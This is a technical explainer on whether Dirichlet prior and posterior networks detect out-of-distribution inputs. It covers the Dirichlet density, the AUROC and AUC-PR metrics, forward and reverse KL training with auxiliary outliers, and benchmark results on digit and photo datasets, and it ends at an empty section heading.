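# Do Dirichlet prior and posterior networks detect unfamiliar inputs without being trained for it?

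## What a Dirichlet network predicts and how its warnings are scored

A Dirichlet network is a neural-network classifier that outputs a probability distribution over class probabilities. An ordinary classifier for cats, dogs and birds outputs one list of probabilities for a picture, such as 98%, 1%, 1%. A Dirichlet network assigns a plausibility to every possible list, and it needs only one forward pass (one run through the network). Its designers want a wide distribution to warn that an input is unfamiliar. The output distribution should be narrow for in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the distribution that produced the training data, and wide for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not.

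*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) introduced the prior network, which learns to give the warning from auxiliary outliers, inputs from outside the task that the designer shows it in training. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduced PostNet, which needs no outliers and derives the warning from a learned density of the training data. Its successor NatPN, from *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), does the same. An alternative to all of these is the ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the warning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still treats ensembles as the gold standard for quality. A Dirichlet network is attractive because it needs only one network and one pass.

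The probabilities from an ordinary classifier are a poor warning of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. Even an output that showed uncertainty would be hard to interpret. Equal probabilities for two classes may mean that the input lies where the classes overlap, which is called aleatoric uncertainty and would not be reduced by more data. Equal probabilities may also mean that the training data contained nothing similar, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty and can be reduced by more data. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the line between the two is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and its input features.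 The distinction still matters for a given classifier, because overlapping classes call for human judgement, while unfamiliar inputs call for new training data.

### Points on a simplex

With three classes, every list of probabilities is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre gives each class a probability of one third. Mathematicians call this triangle, and its counterparts for more classes, the probability simplex. An ordinary classifier outputs one point in the simplex, while a Dirichlet network outputs a probability density over the simplex.

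The density has the form

Dir(μ; α) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁)···Γ(α_K)) × μ₁^(α₁−1) ··· μ_K^(α_K−1),

where μ is the point, K the number of classes and Γ the gamma function, which extends the factorial to real numbers. The positive numbers α₁ to α_K are the concentration parameters, and the network outputs one per class. Their sum α₀ is the precision. The mean of the distribution gives class c the probability α_c/α₀, and this is the network's ordinary prediction. A higher precision with the same mean gives a sharper density around the same point.

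Concentration parameters behave like counts. Suppose the starting belief is (1,1,1), under which all points of the triangle are equally likely. After 100 observations of the first class, Bayes' rule updates the belief to (101,1,1). The 100 added to the prior value of 1 is called the evidence, or pseudo-count. A Dirichlet network predicts such a count without having observed its new input 100 times, so whether the count can be trusted depends on how the network computes it.

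*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives an example using measurements of iris flowers from three species. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network placed its density between the corners of those two species. For a point in an empty part of the measurement space, it gave an almost uniform density, while an ensemble of 50 networks still favoured two of the species. One test point on a tiny data set is weak evidence about reliability, but it shows the behaviour designers want.

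### Sure, ambiguous, unfamiliar

Two scores condense the shape of the density into a single number. Differential entropy measures how widely the density spreads over the simplex. Malinin and Gales give the closed form

H = Σ ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σ (α_c − 1)(ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀)),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. Mutual information measures how much the true label would teach about the position of μ. It equals the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the points under the density, or

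I = −Σ (α_c/α₀)(ln(α_c/α₀) − ψ(α_c + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1)).

For the flat case (1,1,1), the density is constant at 2, so the differential entropy is −ln 2, or −0.69. Differential entropy can be negative, and only the order of the values matters here. The mean is one third for each class, with entropy ln 3 = 1.099. The average entropy of the points is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, and the difference, 0.265, is the mutual information. For (101,1,1), the gamma terms of the differential entropy are −ln(101 × 102) = −9.24 and the digamma terms are 100 × (1/101 + 1/102) = 1.97, which sum to −7.27.

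| Case | Concentration parameters | Precision | Mean prediction | Entropy of the mean | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.981, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.11 | −7.27 | 0.0082 |
| Ambiguous | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 102.9 | one third each | 1.10 | −3.46 | 0.0097 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | one third each | 1.10 | −0.69 | 0.265 |

The ambiguous and the unfamiliar input have the same mean prediction, so no score computed from class probabilities alone can tell them apart. Precision can, because it is 102.9 for the ambiguous input and 3 for the unfamiliar one. Mutual information follows precision closely here. It is about 27 times higher for the unfamiliar input than for the ambiguous one, and nearly equal for the sure and ambiguous inputs. Differential entropy also separates sure from ambiguous, and Malinin and Gales remark that it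 picks up some of the aleatoric uncertainty. A user who wants to detect only unfamiliar inputs therefore has reason to look at precision or mutual information first, although an experiment described below gave the opposite result.

### What ordinary training leaves open

The table describes what the numbers would mean if a network produced them for the right inputs, but nothing in standard training makes it do so.

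Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one training example is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a Dirichlet network computes its concentration parameters as α_c = exp(z_c), where the z_c are the outputs of its last layer, then its predicted probability of class c is exp(z_c)/Σ_k exp(z_k), the ordinary softmax formula. Adding a constant b to every z_c multiplies every concentration parameter by exp(b). This factor cancels in the fraction, so the class probabilities and the loss don't change.

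The concentration parameters (1010,10,10), (101,1,1) and (10.1,0.1,0.1) therefore all give the correct first class a probability of 98.1% and a cross-entropy of 0.0196. Their precisions are 1030, 103 and 10.3, and their mutual information is 0.001, 0.008 and 0.036. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_c is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if c is the correct class. These derivatives sum to zero, so the loss has no gradient along the direction that changes only precision. This is why Malinin and Gales call precision degenerate under cross-entropy. The network still outputs a precision for every input, but only as a by-product of its weights.

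A different loss can fix this on the training inputs. For instance, averaging the cross-entropy over the whole Dirichlet density, instead of taking it at the mean, gives ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) for the correct class y. This loss depends on scale, since it is 0.01970 for (101,1,1) and 0.01962 for (1010,10,10), so minimizing it favors ever sharper densities until another term in the loss limits them. In the PostNet paper, Charpentier and colleagues describe ordinary cross-entropy as the special case in which the distribution has shrunk to a single point, and conclude that it is unsuited to learning a distribution with any spread.

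No such repair reaches inputs that never occur in training. A training loss is an average over examples,

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

and an input that is not among the x_i contributes no term to it. Take two networks that agree on every training picture of cats, dogs and birds. Shown a photograph of a chair, one outputs (1,1,1) and the other (1000,1,1). Their losses are identical, whatever the function ℓ. The training data do constrain the output for the chair indirectly, since the same weights process every picture, but how they do so is a matter of architecture, initial weights and the course of optimisation. It may well go wrong. Charpentier and colleagues, in the NatPN paper, cite earlier work showing that networks built from ReLU units, a standard piecewise-linear component, become overconfident far from their training data. The PostNet paper makes a related point about prior networks: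 nothing bounds the imaginary observations summed over the entire input space, and they can far exceed the N real ones. Ulmer and colleagues, surveying the field, likewise call the neat densities of the textbook pictures idealised, since ordinary training does not encourage them.

Something other than the fit to labelled data must therefore set precision on unfamiliar inputs. Training with auxiliary outliers does this by adding loss terms for inputs outside the task, and density models do it by limiting the total evidence the network can assign. Testing whether either method sets precision for unfamiliar inputs in general, or only near the data it was built on, requires a way to score warnings.

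### AUROC and AUC-PR

The usual test mixes ID and OOD inputs, gives each an uncertainty score, and measures how well the score separates the two groups, one of which counts as the positives. Any threshold on the score then gives a true-positive rate, or recall (the share of positives above the threshold), a false-positive rate (the share of negatives above it), and a precision (the share of positives among all inputs above it). This precision is unrelated to the precision α₀ of a Dirichlet distribution.

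AUROC is the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Perfect separation gives 100%, random scores give 50%, and a completely inverted ranking gives 0%. AUC-PR, which many papers write as AUPR, is the area under the curve that plots detection precision against recall.

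Suppose two OOD inputs, treated as positives, have scores 0.26 and 0.05, and three ID inputs have scores 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six OOD–ID pairs, so AUROC is 83.3%. A common approximation of AUC-PR averages the detection precision at each positive. Here the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, which also average 83.3%. If we replace each ID input with ten copies of itself, AUROC stays at 83.3% (50 of 60 pairs). But the precision at the second positive drops to 2/12, so the average falls to 58.3%, even though the detector is exactly as good as before.

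Because AUROC ignores the mix of the test set, its chance level is always 50%, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in reinforcement learning, points out. Chance for AUC-PR is the share p of positives in the test set: a random ranking has on average the same fraction p of positives above every threshold. Nor does AUC-PR start from zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out the score of the worst possible ranking, in which every negative comes before the first positive. At recall r the detector has then collected a share rp of the test set as true positives and all the negatives, a share 1 − p, so its detection precision is rp/(rp + 1 − p). Integrating over r from 0 to 1 gives the floor

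AUC-PR(min) = 1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)/p.

When half the test set is positive, the lowest possible score is 1 + ln 0.5, or 30.7%. A detector gets this score if it ranks every negative above every positive.

The test sets in these papers often differ in size. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, and SVHN, photographs of house numbers, has 26,032. With the CIFAR-10 images as positives, p is 0.278, so chance is 27.8% and the floor is 15.4%. With the SVHN images as positives, chance rises to 72.2% and the floor to 50.8%. An AUC-PR of 60% would therefore be far better than guessing if the CIFAR-10 images were the positives, but worse than guessing if the SVHN images were. Papers differ in this choice. Malinin and Gales treat the OOD inputs as positives, while *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017)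 reports both versions, as AUPR-Out and AUPR-In.

Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance value beside each result, which is useful because AUC-PR can be high when chance is high. In one test, they used the class probabilities of a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal to pick out text from weblogs. With the newspaper words as positives, AUC-PR was 88%, but chance was 86% and AUROC was 61%. The same problem arises when the positives are a classifier's own mistakes, because the error rate then sets p. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that a higher AUC-PR can then come from either a better detector or a worse classifier. In the 2016 baseline experiments, mistakes on handwritten digits (1.69% of the test set) gave an AUROC of 97% and an AUC-PR of 48%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 20.7% mistakes, AUROC was lower, at 87%, but AUC-PR was higher,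 at 62%.

Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise still reached an AUROC of 90% at telling noise from digits, because it was generally even more confident about real digits. Running a detector also requires a threshold, which a good AUROC does not provide. The 2017 paper on image detection therefore also reports the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, which is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

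The choice of uncertainty score can matter as much as the choice of metric. Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on handwritten digits and tested it against Omniglot, a set of characters from many alphabets. On clean images, differential entropy reached an AUROC of 100.0% and mutual information 99.5%. They then added strong random noise to the inputs in both training and testing, which made the digits hard to tell apart. Differential entropy still reached 99.8%, but mutual information fell to 22.3%, far below chance, so it usually ranked digits as less familiar than the Omniglot characters. This runs against what the three worked cases suggest, and is a reason to compute several scores rather than settle on one in advance. The network had seen synthetic outliers during training, so the experiment compares ways to score a density that training had already shaped on unfamiliar inputs.

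## Training a prior network on auxiliary outliers

A prior network trains on a mix of in-distribution data and auxiliary outliers, with a flat target distribution for the outliers. Malinin and Gales published this method in 2018 and changed its loss function in 2019 because the original produces the wrong uncertainty where classes overlap. The same fault probably explains the odd result with noisy digits.

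### A sharp target and a flat one

Ordinary training data provide a label for each input, but a prior network needs a distribution over the simplex as its target, so the designer has to construct one. In the 2018 version, the target is a sharp Dirichlet at the corner of the correct class for an in-distribution input and the flat Dirichlet (1, ..., 1) for an outlier.

The network learns to match these targets by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution p is from another distribution q:

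KL[p ‖ q] = ∫ p(μ) ln(p(μ)/q(μ)) dμ.

It is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and its value generally changes when p and q swap places. The loss has one term for each kind of input,

L = E_in KL[Dir(target) ‖ Dir(α(x))] + E_out KL[Dir(1, ..., 1) ‖ Dir(α(x))],

where E_in is the average over ID inputs and E_out the average over outliers. For a target with concentration parameters β, the divergence has the closed form

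KL[Dir(β) ‖ Dir(α)] = ln Γ(β₀) − ln Γ(α₀) + Σ (ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(β_c)) + Σ (β_c − α_c)(ψ(β_c) − ψ(β₀)).

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss depends on precision. If the target is (101, 1, 1), the outputs (1010, 10, 10), (101, 1, 1) and (10.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same mean but KL divergences of 7.94, 0 and 2.13.

The designer specifies the ID target by its mean and its precision. Using the one-hot label as the mean would set the concentration parameters of the wrong classes to zero, which a Dirichlet does not allow, and Malinin and Gales found that targets close to this limit make the loss hard to optimise. They therefore smooth the mean by giving each wrong class a small share ε and the correct class the remaining 1 − (K − 1)ε. With three classes, a target precision of 100 and ε = 0.01, the target is (98,1,1).

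They set the target precision by hand, at 1000 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), and at 100 for CIFAR-10. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they also added a cross-entropy term to the loss.

### The fault where classes overlap

Suppose three classes overlap completely in some region, so that near-identical training inputs carry each label a third of the time. The network should output a sharp density at the centre of the triangle there, but the targets for these inputs are (101,1,1), (1,101,1) and (1,1,101), and none of them peaks at the centre.

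*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) showed that the original loss, now called forward KL, averages these targets into a mixture with a peak in every corner. Forward KL heavily penalises an output with little density where the target has much, so the best single Dirichlet spreads towards all three corners. In this example, the concentration parameters with the lowest average loss, found numerically, are (0.22, 0.22, 0.22). Because they are below 1, the density is highest at the edges and corners and lowest in the middle.

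The 2019 paper swaps the two distributions, making the loss KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(target)], or reverse KL. The best output in the example is then the average of the three targets, (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which gives the sharp central density the designer wants.

| Best output for | Concentration parameters | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes, forward KL | 0.22 each | 0.66 | 0.66 | −4.2 |
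| Overlapping classes, reverse KL | 34.3 each | 103 | 0.0097 | −3.46 |
| Outlier, either loss | 1 each | 3 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

When a prior network is trained with forward KL, an ambiguous in-distribution input has lower precision and higher mutual information than an outlier, so both scores rank the two in the wrong order. Differential entropy still ranks them correctly. This would explain why mutual information failed on the noisy digits while differential entropy did not. The noise made the classes overlap, and the network was trained with forward KL.

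Malinin and Gales saw the fault on artificial data with three heavily overlapping clusters and a thin shell of outliers around them. After forward-KL training, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. After reverse-KL training, it was low inside the data and high outside.

Forward-KL training also hurt classification when Malinin and Gales dropped the extra cross-entropy term. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 14.7% of test images after forward-KL training and 7.5% after reverse-KL training, against 8.0% for an ordinary classifier. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) covers both losses with a single objective but sets forward KL aside because reverse KL is known to outperform it. The problem comes from building targets out of single labels, and forward KL is still a sensible loss when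 the true target distribution is available for every input, as Malinin and Gales stress.

### The best output for any input

The averaging rule behind the reverse-KL result follows from the shape of the Dirichlet density. Its logarithm is

ln Dir(μ; β) = Σ (β_c − 1) ln μ_c + a term that does not contain μ.

Apart from the last term, this is linear in β. If several targets β⁽ⁱ⁾ apply to the same input with weights w_i that add up to 1, then

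Σ w_i KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β⁽ⁱ⁾)] = KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β̄)] + constant, where β̄ = Σ w_i β⁽ⁱ⁾.

The minimum lies at α = β̄, the weighted average of the targets.

Malinin and Gales derive this for the class labels of ID data. They add that the concentration parameters interpolate near the boundary with the outliers, to a degree set by the weight on the outlier loss, but they give no formula. The formula below is derived here from their loss and appears in neither of their papers.

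Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the ID training data and the outliers at the input x, and let P(c|x) be the probability of class c among ID data at x. The target for class c is v + 1 for that class and 1 for the others, so v is the target evidence. The factor g multiplies the outlier loss. At x, the target for class c then has weight p_in(x)P(c|x), and the flat target has weight g·p_out(x). Dividing by the sum of the weights and averaging gives

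α_c(x) = 1 + v · P(c|x) · r(x), with r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + g·p_out(x)).

The precision is therefore K + v·r(x). For three classes, v = 100 and g = 1:

| At this input | r | Best precision |
|---|---|---|
| ID data are nine times denser than outliers | 0.9 | 93 |
| Both are equally dense | 0.5 | 53 |
| Outliers are 99 times denser than ID data | 0.01 | 4 |
| Neither occurs | 0/0 | undetermined |

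The precision does not depend on class overlap. If r = 0.5 and the class probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the best output is (46,6,1), whose precision is still 53. Where there are no outliers, r = 1 and the precision is K + v. This matches a limit that Malinin and Gales derive differently, by approximating the digamma function.

Only the ratio of the two densities matters. An input that is extremely rare in the ID data but ten times rarer among the outliers has an r of 10/11 and a best precision of 94, so the network should treat it as familiar. Raising g lowers the network's precision everywhere, including on the ID training data. With g = 10, the precision in the first row of the table drops from 93 to 50.

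In the last row, any output gives the same loss. The photograph of a chair falls into this row if neither the training pictures nor the outliers contain anything like it. The formula is idealised in the other rows too, because it treats the output for each input as independent, while a real network uses the same weights for all inputs.

The gap between ID inputs and outliers also shrinks as the number of classes grows. With v = 100 and three classes, the best precision is 103 for a clear ID input and 3 for an outlier, but with 100 classes the values are 200 and 100, a factor of only 2. Mutual information also separates them less with 100 classes, at 0.21 for the clear ID input and 0.42 for the outlier. The ordinary prediction gets worse too, because the other 99 classes get 0.5% each, which leaves 101/200, or 50.5%, for the correct class. Someone with many classes should therefore raise v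 along with K.

### Choosing the outliers

The loss does not determine the network's output where the in-distribution and outlier training densities are both zero, so a designer wants outliers that cover as much as possible of the range of inputs the network will receive in use.

Uniform noise could in theory serve as the outlier set, because its density is positive for every possible input, but it covers the space of images too sparsely. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) used it successfully in two dimensions, with 600 points spread evenly over a square outside three clusters of training points. A grid with ten steps along each axis has 100 cells in two dimensions, but 10^3072 cells for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 dimensions. No practical number of noise images comes near most photographs,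 and a network can achieve a low loss by learning to recognise static.

Using a different real data set as the outliers places them among natural images, where unfamiliar inputs are likely to lie, and such a set is easy to obtain. Nandy and colleagues chose this option over generated outliers because it is more practical and, according to earlier work they cite, performs better. The set should not contain the ID classes, since r would then fall on legitimate inputs. CIFAR-100 can serve as the outlier set for CIFAR-10 because, as Malinin and Gales note, the two are similar but have no classes in common. However, a data set covers only its own region. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a dataset-dependent assumption that the chosen outliers represent those at test time, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) likewise warns that training on outliers does not guarantee robustness to every type.

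Generated samples can sit at the edge of the ID data, where the network has to switch from sharp to flat Dirichlets. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales fitted a factor-analysis model, which produces images from 50 random numbers, and increased the variance of those numbers to push the samples outwards. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate method, EDL-GEN, which encodes a training image with a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images into a latent space and reconstructs them), adds noise to the code and decodes the result. One auxiliary network pushes the noisy codes to look like real ones, and another pushes the decoded images to be distinguishable from real ones, which keeps the samples close to the data without copying them.

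Good generators are hard to build for complicated images, and Malinin and Gales did not address the problem for their photographic data sets. They also tried slightly perturbed ID images as outliers to detect adversarial attacks. Outside image recognition, there may be no obvious source of outliers. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), which applies reverse-KL prior networks to malware, notes that suitable outliers are difficult to find or generate.

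Training on outliers also affects what precision means on ID data. Davies and colleagues compared prior networks and EDL-GEN, which both use outliers, with evidential deep learning, which trains Dirichlet classifiers without outliers and penalises evidence for wrong classes. In the evidential networks, precision depended on the true class, and in some text tasks it identified the class about as accurately as the classifier did. This link was weak or absent in prior networks and EDL-GEN. Davies and colleagues attribute the link in evidential networks to the penalty, which lowers the evidence near class boundaries and so mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

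### What the original experiments found

The 2018 experiments compared prior networks with an ordinary classifier and with dropout sampling, which runs one network many times while randomly switching off units. The table shows AUROC, using the entropy of the class probabilities as the score for the ordinary classifier and differential entropy for the prior network. The test sets include Semeion (handwritten digits), LSUN (photographs of scenes), and TinyImageNet (photographs of objects in 200 classes).

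| ID data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Ordinary classifier | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factor-analysis samples | Semeion | 92.9% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | Factor-analysis samples | SVHN | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Factor-analysis samples | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unseen images | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 99.8% |
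| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, unseen images | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 88.7% | 94.6% |

The prior network scores highest in every row, but the rows are not equally good evidence that it detects unfamiliar inputs. In two of them, the test outliers are unseen images from the same data set as the training outliers. Malinin and Gales call the near-perfect score on CIFAR-10 unsurprising for this reason. CIFAR-100, LSUN and TinyImageNet are new to the SVHN network, but they contain photographs, like its training outliers, and none of them looks like a cropped house number. Dropout sampling also came closer to the prior network on SVHN than the ordinary classifier did, scoring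 95.4% to 97.1%.

The CIFAR-10 network's 98.5% on SVHN is more informative, since house numbers look little like the objects in CIFAR-100. The MNIST network's training outliers were all synthetic, so all its tests used a different kind of input. But except for Semeion, the MNIST tasks were already easy for an ordinary classifier. Semeion images are also valid digits. According to Malinin and Gales, they differ from MNIST mainly in having no margin around the digit, so a network that flags them is detecting a change of format. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the user wants to reject.

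In 2019, Malinin and Gales repeated the comparison with both losses, five training runs each, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks. This time they used mutual information as the score.

| ID data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 89.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 93.2% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
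| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.3% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 78.9% | – | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 85.6% | – | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | – | 57.8% |

On CIFAR-10, reverse KL beat forward KL on all three test sets, although the difference on SVHN was well within the variation between runs. The CIFAR-100 results varied far more across test sets. The same network separated LSUN perfectly but did barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble was almost 19 points ahead.

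Malinin and Gales attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the classifier and the choice of outliers, not the loss. The formula for r supports this explanation. Training contrasted CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet, so if a CIFAR-10 picture resembles CIFAR-100 more than it resembles TinyImageNet, a network that follows the formula treats it as familiar.

A rerun by Nandy and colleagues supports this reading. They trained reverse-KL networks on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and got an AUROC of 89.3% on LSUN. Malinin and Gales got 100.0% with TinyImageNet as the outliers. The two groups used different code and settings, so the choice of outliers may not explain the whole difference.

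### Widening the gap in precision

Nandy and colleagues also objected to the flat target. They argued that reverse-KL networks output flatter densities for ambiguous ID inputs than for clear ones, which makes the ambiguous ones hard to tell from outliers. This argument only partly holds at the optimum derived above, where an ambiguous input has a flatter density than a clear one but the same precision.

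Their measurements show that either trained networks deviate from that optimum or hard images also lie closer to the outliers. They used precision to detect a reverse-KL network's mistakes and reached an AUROC of 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.1% on CIFAR-100. If precision were unrelated to difficulty, both values would be near 50%.

Their remedy gives outliers concentration parameters well below 1, so that precision falls far below K. They train the class probabilities with cross-entropy, using a uniform target for outliers, and control precision with a separate term,

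−(λ/K) Σ sigmoid(z_c),

where z_c = ln α_c and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A positive λ for ID inputs rewards large concentration parameters, and a negative λ for outliers rewards small ones. The sigmoid keeps the term bounded. Using the precision itself instead would let the term grow without limit and swamp the cross-entropy, and in practice it made the training loss break down numerically.

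Nandy and colleagues aim for z_c of about 5 on in-distribution inputs and −5 on outliers, which corresponds to concentration parameters of about 148 and 0.007. In their three-class illustration, the mutual information of an outlier rises from 0.1 to 0.84 when its concentration parameters change from (3,3,3) to (0.1,0.1,0.1).

Keeping reverse KL and lowering the outlier target to 0.1, a seemingly simpler change, reduced AUROC on TinyImageNet from 83.8% to 80.4% for the CIFAR-100 classifier in their test. They attribute this to such targets leaving the concentration parameters uncontrolled. But the KL divergence still has its only minimum at the target, so the more likely cause is difficulty reaching that minimum during training.

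With CIFAR-100 as ID data, CIFAR-10 as training outliers and TinyImageNet as test outliers, the new loss raised AUROC by mutual information from 83.8% with reverse KL to 94.5%. A version that kept a positive λ for outliers, and therefore roughly flat densities, reached 92.2%. So most of the gain came from replacing the loss, and only about two points from the fractional concentration parameters. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, reverse KL already reached 97.8% on TinyImageNet, and the new loss added 1.2 points.

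This variant also requires a different score. Its densities for outliers have extremely sharp peaks at the corners, so their differential entropy is very low, and the AUROC of differential entropy in the last test was 6.0%.

The formula raises the question of whether the Dirichlet is needed. With g = 1, r is what an ideal two-class classifier would output if it were trained to separate equal numbers of ID examples and outliers. Nandy and colleagues trained such a classifier and compared it with their own networks, for which they picked the best-performing score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the two were within half a point of each other on four of five test sets. On the fifth, the object photographs of STL-10, the two-class classifier scored higher, with 93.7% against 85.3%. With the roles of the two CIFAR sets reversed, it scored lower on all five, with 65.4% against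 85.2% on images of textures. Both kinds of network had trained on the same ID images and outliers, so the gap on textures comes from how each one extrapolates beyond them.

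## Testing on outliers that were kept out of training

Testing how a prior network extrapolates means training it with outliers from one data source, such as pictures of clothes, and then measuring how well it detects outliers from other sources, such as letters or faces. New images from the same source as the training outliers don't count as unseen, because a high score on them shows only that training worked. Results for seen and unseen sources therefore need separate columns.

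Most of the test sets Malinin and Gales used came from families not seen in training, and AUROC on them ranged from 57.8% to 100.0%. Charpentier and colleagues, who designed PostNet and NatPN to train without outliers, also ran this test on prior networks. In the PostNet paper, they argue that outlier training cannot work in general because no explicit set can represent everything outside the data distribution, and they call the attempt "hopeless".

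### Digits, clothes and Japanese characters

For the PostNet paper, Charpentier and colleagues trained prior networks on MNIST digits and tested them on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes). They also tested them on out-of-domain data, which they made by leaving both sets unscaled, so that pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Some of the prior networks used uniform noise as training outliers, because Charpentier and colleagues considered it unfair to train on the actual test outliers. Another used FashionMNIST, which makes FashionMNIST a seen family for that network.

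The table gives AUC-PR in percent, with the digits as positives. The score is the Dirichlet precision for the prior networks and the variance of the predicted probability for the ensemble.

| Network | Training outliers | KMNIST | FashionMNIST | Out-of-domain KMNIST | Out-of-domain FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, reverse KL | Uniform noise | 53.8 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Prior network, reverse KL | FashionMNIST | 78.1 | 100.0 (seen) | 9.1 | 87.5 |
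| Prior network, forward KL | Uniform noise | 93.4 | 98.2 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Ensemble of ten | None | 96.5 | 96.8 | 42.3 | 37.7 |

The paper does not report a chance level for these scores, but the lowest score, 8.94%, sets an upper limit on it. With equal numbers of digits and outliers, AUC-PR cannot fall below 30.7%, so outliers must have far outnumbered digits. The formula for the minimum AUC-PR implies that digits made up at most about 17% of the test images, and chance AUC-PR equals that share. If the scaled and unscaled tests used the same number of images, the 53.8% on KMNIST is at least about three times chance, but still poor compared with the 96.5% of an ensemble that had seen no outliers.

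The network trained with clothes as outliers recognised clothes perfectly, but it was worse than the ensemble at telling Japanese characters from digits. This may be because the best precision, derived in the previous section, depends on how dense the digits are at an input relative to the training outliers, and a white pen stroke on a black background looks more like a digit than a shirt. A network that learned to separate strokes from garments would therefore give the characters high precision.

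The result with uniform noise is harder to explain by the formula alone. Noise covers every possible image in theory, so the best output for a Japanese character is flat, but the samples are too sparse to teach the network that. Training on noise left much of a network's behavior on KMNIST undetermined. The forward-KL network trained on the same kind of outliers scored 93.4% there, 40 points more than the reverse-KL network, although reverse KL is usually the better loss. The choice of score does not explain the weak result, because the reverse-KL network's AUC-PR was almost the same with mutual information (54.9%) as with precision (54.1%) in a separate comparison.

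Out-of-domain images defeated all three prior networks on KMNIST. Scores near the floor mean that almost every unscaled image received a higher precision than almost every digit. This follows from how such networks extrapolate. A network with ReLU units, or with the similar leaky ReLU units that Charpentier and colleagues used for images, is piecewise linear. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor δ, each output of the last layer eventually follows a straight line, z_c = a_c·δ + b_c. With concentration parameters α_c = exp(z_c), the precision becomes

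α₀ = Σ exp(a_c·δ + b_c),

which shrinks towards zero only if all the slopes a_c are negative. A single positive slope makes it explode. With a slope of 0.1 and δ = 255, that term alone grows by a factor of about 10¹¹. Outliers with pixels between 0 and 1 place no direct constraint on these slopes. The 87.5% on unscaled clothes is the one exception, presumably because an unscaled picture of a shirt lies on the same ray as the scaled shirts from training.

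### Photographs and motor currents

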